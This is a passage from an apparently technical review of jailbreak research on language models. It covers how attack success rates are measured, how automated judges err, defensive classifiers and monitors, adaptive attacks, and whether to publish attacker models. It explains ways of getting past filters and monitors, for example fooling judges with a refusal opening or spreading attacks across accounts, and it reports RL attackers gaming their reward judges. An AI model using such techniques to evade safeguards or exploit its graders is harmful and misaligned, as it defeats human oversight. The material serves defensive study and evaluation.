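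Individual prompts transfer less reliably. Hu and colleagues took the prompts that the untrained attacker had selected after 120 attempts per goal against Llama 3 8B and replayed them on other models. The prompts worked for 24.5% of goals on GPT-4.1-mini and 7.5% on GPT-oss-20B. Both rates are higher than the untrained attacker's success rate with one new attempt but well below its rate with 120 new attempts against either model, even though the replay test used a more lenient measure of success.

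## How attack success is measured and where the numbers mislead

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker and the target, and also on which goals the researchers chose, what they counted as success and how many attempts they allowed.

### Choosing the goals

A jailbreak benchmark combines a list of forbidden requests with a method for scoring the replies. A language model wrote the 520 requests in AdvBench, a benchmark from 2023. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. This repetition gives one subject extra weight and weakens tests on held-out requests. SEMA, for example, trained on 80% of AdvBench and did about as well on the other 20%. Some of those held-out requests probably have near-copies in the training set, so the result is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks.

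Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand for *HarmBench*. Of these, 110 involve an image, and another 100 come with a passage of text that the request refers to, which makes the answer hard to find with a search engine. They set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbid tuning attacks or defences on the test set. They also fixed the length of the target model's replies, because changing it could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under the scoring methods then in use. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is another shared framework for comparing attacks and defences.

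StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that current models refused and that had checkable answers. They wanted a person with internet access to be able to write a good answer within an hour, so that replies would be easy to judge.

Some other lists include requests that aren't really forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them counted as successes without any jailbreak. Of the ten requests listed under political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. An attack can score well on such a list by getting answers the model would have given anyway.

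### A reply that doesn't refuse

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and compared this judge's scores with those from a fine-tuned classifier and from Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's instructions.

One attack translated each request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its attack success rate was 96.0% by phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

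Souly and colleagues had run into the same problem with GPT-4. An earlier paper claimed a 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They designed StrongREJECT's score to measure how much a reply would help the person asking:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and gives it separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. A program then gives refusals a score of 0. For other replies, it rescales each rating to between 0 and 1 and averages the two. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.625. An incoherent reply with the lowest rating for both gets 0, the same as a refusal.

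To check the score, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. The table compares several judges with the median human rating. A positive error means the judge overstates success. The rank correlation shows how closely each judge's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Rank correlation |
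|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Phrase search gives the wrong success rates and also ranks jailbreaks incorrectly, so it can't show which of two jailbreaks is better. StrongREJECT had a slight advantage in this comparison because the replies answered requests from its own benchmark, but the HarmBench classifier did almost as well.

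Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin would answer the requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreaks could change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most often got past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. If an attacker is rewarded only for avoiding refusals, its training does not favor jailbreaks that leave the target able to answer well.

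Even a specific and convincing reply may be wrong. StrongREJECT doesn't test whether instructions would work, and other researchers deliberately count any willing attempt as harmful, whether or not it is correct. Two judges can therefore disagree about the same reply while each correctly applies its own definition of success.

### When failures outnumber successes

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 2% of them truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures.

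| | Attempts | Flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 200 | 180 |
| Failures | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The reported ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 180 of the 670 flagged attacks (about 27%) succeeded. The judge labels about 95% of attempts correctly, but there are so many failed attempts that the small share it mislabels as successes outnumbers the real ones.

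Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

reported ASR = c × s + f × (1 − s)

where s is the true success rate, c is the share of successes the judge catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have flagged 4,500 real successes and 250 failures, and 95% of the flagged attacks would have been real. Precision, the share of flagged attacks that are real, therefore depends on how often attacks succeed. A judge that looks precise on a balanced test set can be very imprecise against a well-defended model.

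This affects a popular correction, which multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In the example, using the 95% from a balanced test set would lower 6.7% only to about 6.3%. The correction works much better if people measure precision on flagged replies from the attack in question. Alternatively, one can solve the equation for s:

s = (reported ASR − f) ÷ (c − f)

This gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. However, the result is very sensitive to f when successes are rare. Assuming f is 4% would give 3.1%, and assuming it is 6% would give 0.8%.

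Judges also make more mistakes on some models than on others, which can distort comparisons between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on the first model and wrongly counts more failures as successes on the second, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The researchers also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error on other models.

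### How often judges are wrong

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges with the majority verdict of three experts and recommends preferring a judge with few false alarms, even if it lowers the measured success rate of every attack. A phrase search wrongly flagged 23% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks, so an attacker that never succeeded could still have a reported success rate of about 23%. A small classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

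*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four open-weight judges on 596 replies that people had labelled for HarmBench. It then added harmless text, such as an opening refusal or a fictional frame, around the harmful replies that each judge had caught, leaving the harmful part intact. The last column shows how often at least one such addition changed the verdict to harmless.

| Judge | Flagged replies that were harmful | Harmful replies flagged | Verdicts changed |
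|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 100% |

The three general-purpose models missed much of the harm, and a single refusal sentence at the start fooled them in 39% to 88% of cases. They are small models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger judge with a careful rubric would probably do better. The 100% figure also comes from only 16 replies. The HarmBench classifier resisted the harmless text, but an attack that used its weights changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, likewise found that current judges, including a commercial judging service from Alibaba, are vulnerable to deliberate attack.

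In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that the automated judges used to score attacks sometimes do no better than guessing. They collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four models under five kinds of attack, then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from the same model above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

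These results look incompatible with the HarmBench classifier's good scores in the other two studies, but the replies were different. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the "coin flip" describes performance on difficult replies, not on all replies. Those are still the replies that determine an ASR. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, which is 22% and close to the 27% in the worked example. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the other way round.)

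Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed with one another and were all wrong.

### Training on the judge's mistakes

RL makes judge errors worse because an attack that only fools the judge earns the same reward as one that works. In the worked example, nearly three-quarters of the rewarded attempts are failures, so most of the reward the attacker receives early in training comes from the judge's mistakes.

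The mistakes can also become more common during training. Suppose one failed attack in ten draws a rambling reply, and the judge wrongly flags half of these replies but no other failures. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, as before. An attacker that learns to draw a rambling reply every time will have a reported ASR of 50% without any real successes. An attack that truly works 20% of the time, and otherwise draws plain refusals, gets an average reward of 0.18. RL will therefore favour attacks that draw rambling replies, and the 5% false-alarm rate measured before training will no longer hold.

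NVIDIA's early malware attacker exploited its detector in much this way. Schwinn and colleagues found a similar problem with attacks that search for a good prompt without training an attacker model. As the searches went on, people didn't rate the replies as consistently more harmful. One such attack, Best-of-N, tries many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply the judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

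Mazeika and colleagues warn that scoring an attack on the measure it was optimised for invites this kind of gaming, and they recommend a separate classifier for the final evaluation. Padmakumar and colleagues followed this principle on unseen goals by scoring the attacks with programs not used in training.

When the reward and the final score share a judge, it can be hard to tell what the attacker has learned. Hu and colleagues included the HarmBench classifier's confidence in the reward for their adapting attacker, and also used the classifier to help determine the final attack success rate. Against Llama 3 8B, removing the classifier's confidence from the reward lowered success from 66% to 46%, slightly below the rate without any adaptation. That confidence may have been the most useful part of the reward, or the attacker may have learned to raise the classifier's scores without eliciting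 more harmful responses. A separate judge, Gemini, also scored the adapting attacker above the one that only sampled, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

Using a different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. People therefore also need to read some of the replies, especially those from late in training, when the attacker has had the most time to learn to exploit the original judge.

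In joint training, the defender can exploit the judge as well. A defender that opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden help would earn a high reward from a judge that weights the opening too heavily. Mazeika and colleagues test classifiers for this error with replies that refuse at first and then comply.

### One attempt or a thousand

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

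1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 3.8% of the time, which is about GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect injections, has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 0.05%, the rate for direct injections, the chance is 39% over 1,000 attempts.

Attempts don't all have the same, independent chance of success, mainly because some goals are much harder than others. An average success rate of 3.8% could mean that every goal has a 3.8% chance, or that attempts always succeed on 3.8% of goals and never on the rest. In the second case, the share of goals achieved stays at 3.8% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real results usually fall between these two cases. Hu and colleagues' untrained attacker achieved 7.5% of goals on Llama 3 8B with one attempt and 49% within 120 attempts. If the chances had been equal and independent,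 it would have achieved practically all of them within 120 attempts.

Attempts at the same goal are also correlated. An attacker that has narrowed to a few tactics keeps repeating what has already failed, and a target that always chooses its most likely words gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. An attacker that learns from the replies can improve its chances. A provider can also end the attack by closing the account, and Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Because of these effects, the only reliable way to learn the success rate at a given budget is to measure it at that budget.

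Papers sometimes compare attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which an attack that varied the target's sampling settings scored 89%, against 31% for an older attack called GCG. The new attack kept the best of 392 replies to each request, whereas GCG got one reply. When they repeated part of the experiment, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, so most of the advantage came from the number of replies. They also sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 50 times with very random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on that model.

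Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budget. A rewriting attack first succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for an attack based on nested fictional scenes. When both could draw at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack's success rate was 16% and the other's was 66%. The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole difference.

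Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts too. If a judge independently mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, it will record a success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt fails. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. With one attempt per request, none of the three scoring methods recorded a success. With 100, the success rates were 100% by phrase search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. An informal reading of the replies put the rate at about 42%, so repetition did produce real successes, but fewer than any of the automated methods reported. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, because they are less likely to all be false alarms.

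### Reading a reported success rate

| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Target version | Which release the researchers attacked, and with what settings |
| Safeguards | Whether the filters and monitoring around the model were switched on |
| Budget | How many attempts each goal allowed, including discarded drafts, and whether the ASR counts attempts or goals |
| Judge | What it counts as success, and whether it also supplied the reward |
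| Human checking | How many verdicts people reviewed, including replies the judge considered safe |
| Held-out goals | Whether the attacker or the defender trained on these goals or on near-copies |
| Diversity | How many different kinds of attack produced the successes |
| Over-refusal | How often the same version of the target refused legitimate requests |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains two very different results for indirect prompt injection. Astra failed against 0.21% of GPT-Red's injections, while Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed.

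Both results apply to the version of Astra that was current at the time, and OpenAI sometimes updates a model without renaming it, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% is a result for the model and its safeguards together. The attempt budgets also differ. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts would be 88%. The real figure could be far lower if the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios.

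With a failure rate this low, the greater danger is a judge that misses successful attacks, since false alarms would only make Astra look worse than it is. If the judge caught only 65% of successful attacks, like the best of Gao's general-purpose models, the true failure rate would be about 0.32%. If it caught 17%, the rate would be about 1.2%. A program that checks whether private data left the system should miss far fewer. Reviewers could easily read every recorded failure, about two per thousand attacks, but they would have to sample the rest to find any that the judge missed.

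Gray Swan's attacks are the better test of unfamiliar methods, but they were a fixed selection, so nobody could adjust them in response to Astra's replies. GPT-Red can adjust its attacks, but they may cover a narrower range.

Neither failure rate measures over-refusal. To rule it out, a reader needs to know how often Astra still completes the user's task when the email or page it has to read contains an injection.

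## Defences around the model

Most of the success rates given so far are for a model on its own. A company that sells access to a model can also put filters around it, monitor how people use it and close accounts. An attacker that trains against such a service needs harmful replies to reward, feedback that separates better prompts from worse ones, and many attempts. The defences below are meant to deny the attacker one of these without changing the model, unlike adversarial training, which changes the model so that it gives fewer harmful replies.

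### Blocking the harmful reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. Both are fine-tuned language models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as Claude writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold.

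The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training uses the rules to write example requests and answers. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreaks, and developers train the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, developers edit the rules and generate new data.

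The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a trick that works once or twice is much less dangerous.

To test a prototype filter, Anthropic invited 405 people to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many of the best reports scored well because the grader gave points for long technical answers that were not much use. Anthropic traced one report's apparent complete success to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter was triggered.

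The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on chemistry questions, and used 23.7% more compute than the model alone. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

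Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing of the older design found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that needs much less. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because an alarm triggers a closer check, not a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

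The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
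| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new architecture uses much less computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but by chance they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025. Their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of that drop. Some of the refused traffic was presumably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be even lower.

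Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results in the table come from human red-teamers, so they don't show how well the filters would resist an attacker model trained against them.

Even an attack that gets past the filters may produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind the older design was vulnerable to, using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

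### A guard trained against an RL attacker

Apple trained ADRAG, a filter for user prompts, against an attacker model. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the filter fast enough for a busy service. For each request, it looks up similar examples, already labelled safe or unsafe, in a database that staff can keep updating. The examples give it context, for instance that someone who asks for songs like one with a violent title is probably looking for music.

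A misleading example can also cause a mistake, so the researchers used PPO to train an attacker model that rewrites the examples to fool the guard. Its reward is

(1 if the guard is wrong, otherwise 0) × (1 − the guard's probability for the correct label)

The guard chooses between two labels, so it is wrong when it gives the correct one a probability below 0.5. The reward is therefore 0 for an attempt that almost succeeds, jumps to just over 0.5 when the guard errs, and rises toward 1 as the guard becomes more confident in its error. RL raised the attacker's success by only about 6% over prompting alone.

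The guard's improvement was also modest. In a controlled comparison, adversarial training raised its average F1 score from 0.563 to 0.600. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect guard scores 1. The score on the WildJailbreak benchmark stayed at 0.950. The adversarial training also included typing errors and poorly matched examples, so the RL attacker's share of the improvement is unknown.

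ADRAG's main advantage is speed. The finished guard has 149 million parameters and responds within six milliseconds, including the lookup. It scores 0.916 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.964 for WildGuard, a model nearly fifty times its size. But all ten benchmarks in the main evaluation are fixed, and an attacker trained against the finished guard might find mistakes that none of them reveals.

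### Making feedback less useful

A blocked attempt can still help train an attacker if the response shows how it failed. The attacker that Liu and colleagues built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia received a higher reward for a prompt that passed the filter and was refused than for one that the filter stopped. That reward works only if the two outcomes look different from outside the service. If the service returned the same message in both cases, more of the attacker's groups would consist of identical failures, which give GRPO no training signal. People whose legitimate requests fail would also learn less about why. The same method can't hide a successful attack, because the attacker sees the harmful reply.

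*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that makes the attacker's feedback go out of date. A small language model rewrites every prompt before the target receives it. In supervised training, the rewriter learns to recover the plain request from a disguised one. RL then rewards rewrites that lead the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

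The rewriter keeps learning while the service runs. When the target refuses a prompt, the defence treats that prompt as an attack and updates the rewriter so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts. By the time the attacker has adjusted its prompt in response to the last refusal, the defence may have changed.

Someone who tries small variations of one prompt would keep pushing the rewriter in the same direction until it overfitted to that prompt. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update g into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part at right angles to them, and shrink the parallel part:

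new update = λ × g(parallel) + g(perpendicular)

With λ set to 0.01, if recent updates all changed the first of two weights and the next update is (3, 4), the rewriter's weights change by (0.03, 4). In an ablation on Llama 3, leaving out this damping raised the attack success rate by 10.9 points, more than leaving out any other component tested.

LLMStinger, one of the five attacks in the experiments, trains its attacker with RL on feedback from the target. The table gives its success rates as judged by Llama Guard. The third column shows the best earlier prompt-rewriting defence on each target.

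| Target | No defence | Best earlier defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 54% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 90% | 66% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 68% | 62% | 36% |

Updating the rewriter lowered the attack success rate by another 14 to 26 percentage points, but about a third of the attacks still worked. The test also favoured the defence, because roughly one prompt in three was harmful. That gave the rewriter far more attacks to learn from than it would get on a real service, where attacks are rare.

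Another weakness is that the update rule responds only to refusals. The defence therefore learns nothing from an attack that succeeds, and a wrongful refusal teaches it to refuse similar requests. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by mixing in old training examples, including harmless ones. With the defence on, GPT-4o mini's perplexity on harmless questions, a measure of how closely its output fits a reference answer, improved from 6.8 to 5.9 (lower is better). The rewriter without updates did slightly better, at 5.7. Perplexity doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the model refused.

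### Limiting the number of attempts

Automated attacks usually need many queries. PISmith's published training schedule used about 45,000. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, on Constitutional Classifiers, that took about 660,000 queries and raised enough flags to get its user banned from many real services.

Counting alarms per account can turn a mediocre filter into a useful one. Suppose a service suspends any account that sets off three alarms in 100 requests. If each of an ordinary user's requests has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, that user reaches three alarms in about one of every 50,000 sets of 100 requests. An attacker whose prompts set off the filter 10% of the time reaches three alarms in 99.8% of such sets. The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, so it understates the risk of suspension for a chemist whose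 legitimate questions all look suspicious for the same reason.

A service can also compare each new query with earlier ones and flag sequences that are too similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reviews this idea in the older field of adversarial examples, where attackers probe a classifier with many similar inputs. Innocent sequences, such as stills from a security camera, can also trigger the detector, and an attacker with several accounts can avoid any check that looks at one account at a time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests making disposable accounts harder to get, for instance by verifying identity or payment, and notes that rapid switching between accounts may itself be noticeable.

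*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and assigns it to the nearest cluster of similar requests, regardless of who sent them. Once a cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model examines its requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

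Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks and spread over many accounts. In simulated traffic, it caught these about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. During two months of red-teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. Mode collapse should make an RL-trained attacker easier to catch this way, and a diversity reward should make it harder. The monitor's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew, and the main simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a large service would have.

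Monitors vary widely in how many jailbreaks they catch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports one that caught 95.9% of working jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one prompt in 10,000 were a working jailbreak, a million prompts would produce about 96 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so an alarm could justify a second check but not a ban. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that followed whole conversations for signs of growing harm flagged 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the other conversations, which is worse than choosing at random.

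Better identification of users would help monitors that work across accounts, but people can share answers outside the service, where no monitor can detect them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that stronger identity checks narrow this gap but reduce access and privacy.

### Attackers that trained elsewhere

Limits on the number of attempts do much less against an attacker model that has already been trained. Anyone with enough computing power can train one against an open-weight model, where no provider monitors the queries, and then send the target only a handful of prompts. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded within ten attempts in nearly half of test cases against a model it had never trained against, and ten attempts can look much like an ordinary user rephrasing a question.

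Providers still benefit from keeping attackers from training on the real target. The same attacker became more than twice as successful against Muse Spark 1.2 after further training on that model. A provider that detected and stopped the training early could have prevented much of that increase. An open model used for practice also lacks the provider's filters, so the attacker may first encounter them when it attacks the real service. Those filters matter more than any account limit against someone who sends few prompts, because they can block the first attempt.

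### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A filter that stops every attack in a collection may still fail against an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, ranging from added instructions to adversarial training. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them.

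For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack most likely to work and adapted it. The options were gradient methods, an attacker model trained with GRPO, an automated search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that remind the model of the user's task, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The RL attacker reached 98% against a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

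The researchers gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also tested each defence separately. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a service that combines several defences and closes suspicious accounts, where the number of attempts matters a great deal.

A poor result against fixed attacks is enough to reject a defence, but a good result is very little evidence that the defence is robust. A developer should train or adapt the attacker against the complete defence, raise the attacker's budget until its success rate levels off, and report how that rate grows with the number of attempts. Human testers should also attack the defence, since they may find methods the automated attacker misses.

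The defences in this section meet that standard to different degrees. Anthropic told its red-teamers how the 2025 filters worked, and Brown and colleagues gave their red-teamers full access to the monitor. Kaneko and colleagues ran attacks that adjust to the target's replies, but those methods were older than the defence and did not account for its updates. ADRAG's published scores come from fixed benchmarks.

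### Publishing an attacker model

Testing of this kind needs strong attackers, and developers disagree about who should have them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it deploys. According to OpenAI's announcement, this keeps malicious skills away from adversaries while its production models still benefit from training against GPT-Red. Some academic groups instead publish their attackers' weights or code. For example, Jailbreak-R1 is available to download, and the code for Self-RedTeam is public.

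Hu and colleagues published Jailbreak-R1 and Paulus and colleagues published Self-RedTeam, which lets others check their results. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the results for GPT-Red. Published attackers also help developers who can't afford to train their own.

The main argument for restricting the release of attacker models is that some also work on models they have never seen, so they remain useful to criminals after their original targets are gone. Nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Publication also saves criminals from training their own attacker, which would take thousands of queries that might reveal what they were doing.

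How much harm releasing an attacker model could do depends on the model. Jailbreak-R1 has seven billion parameters and is no better than a public rewriting procedure on most of the targets Hu and colleagues tested, so withholding it would probably prevent little harm. GPT-Red started from one of OpenAI's strongest models and trained at a scale that few others could afford, so releasing it could give outsiders abilities they could not otherwise get. Outside researchers could still check GPT-Red without a copy if OpenAI ran it for them and let them choose the targets, goals and judge.
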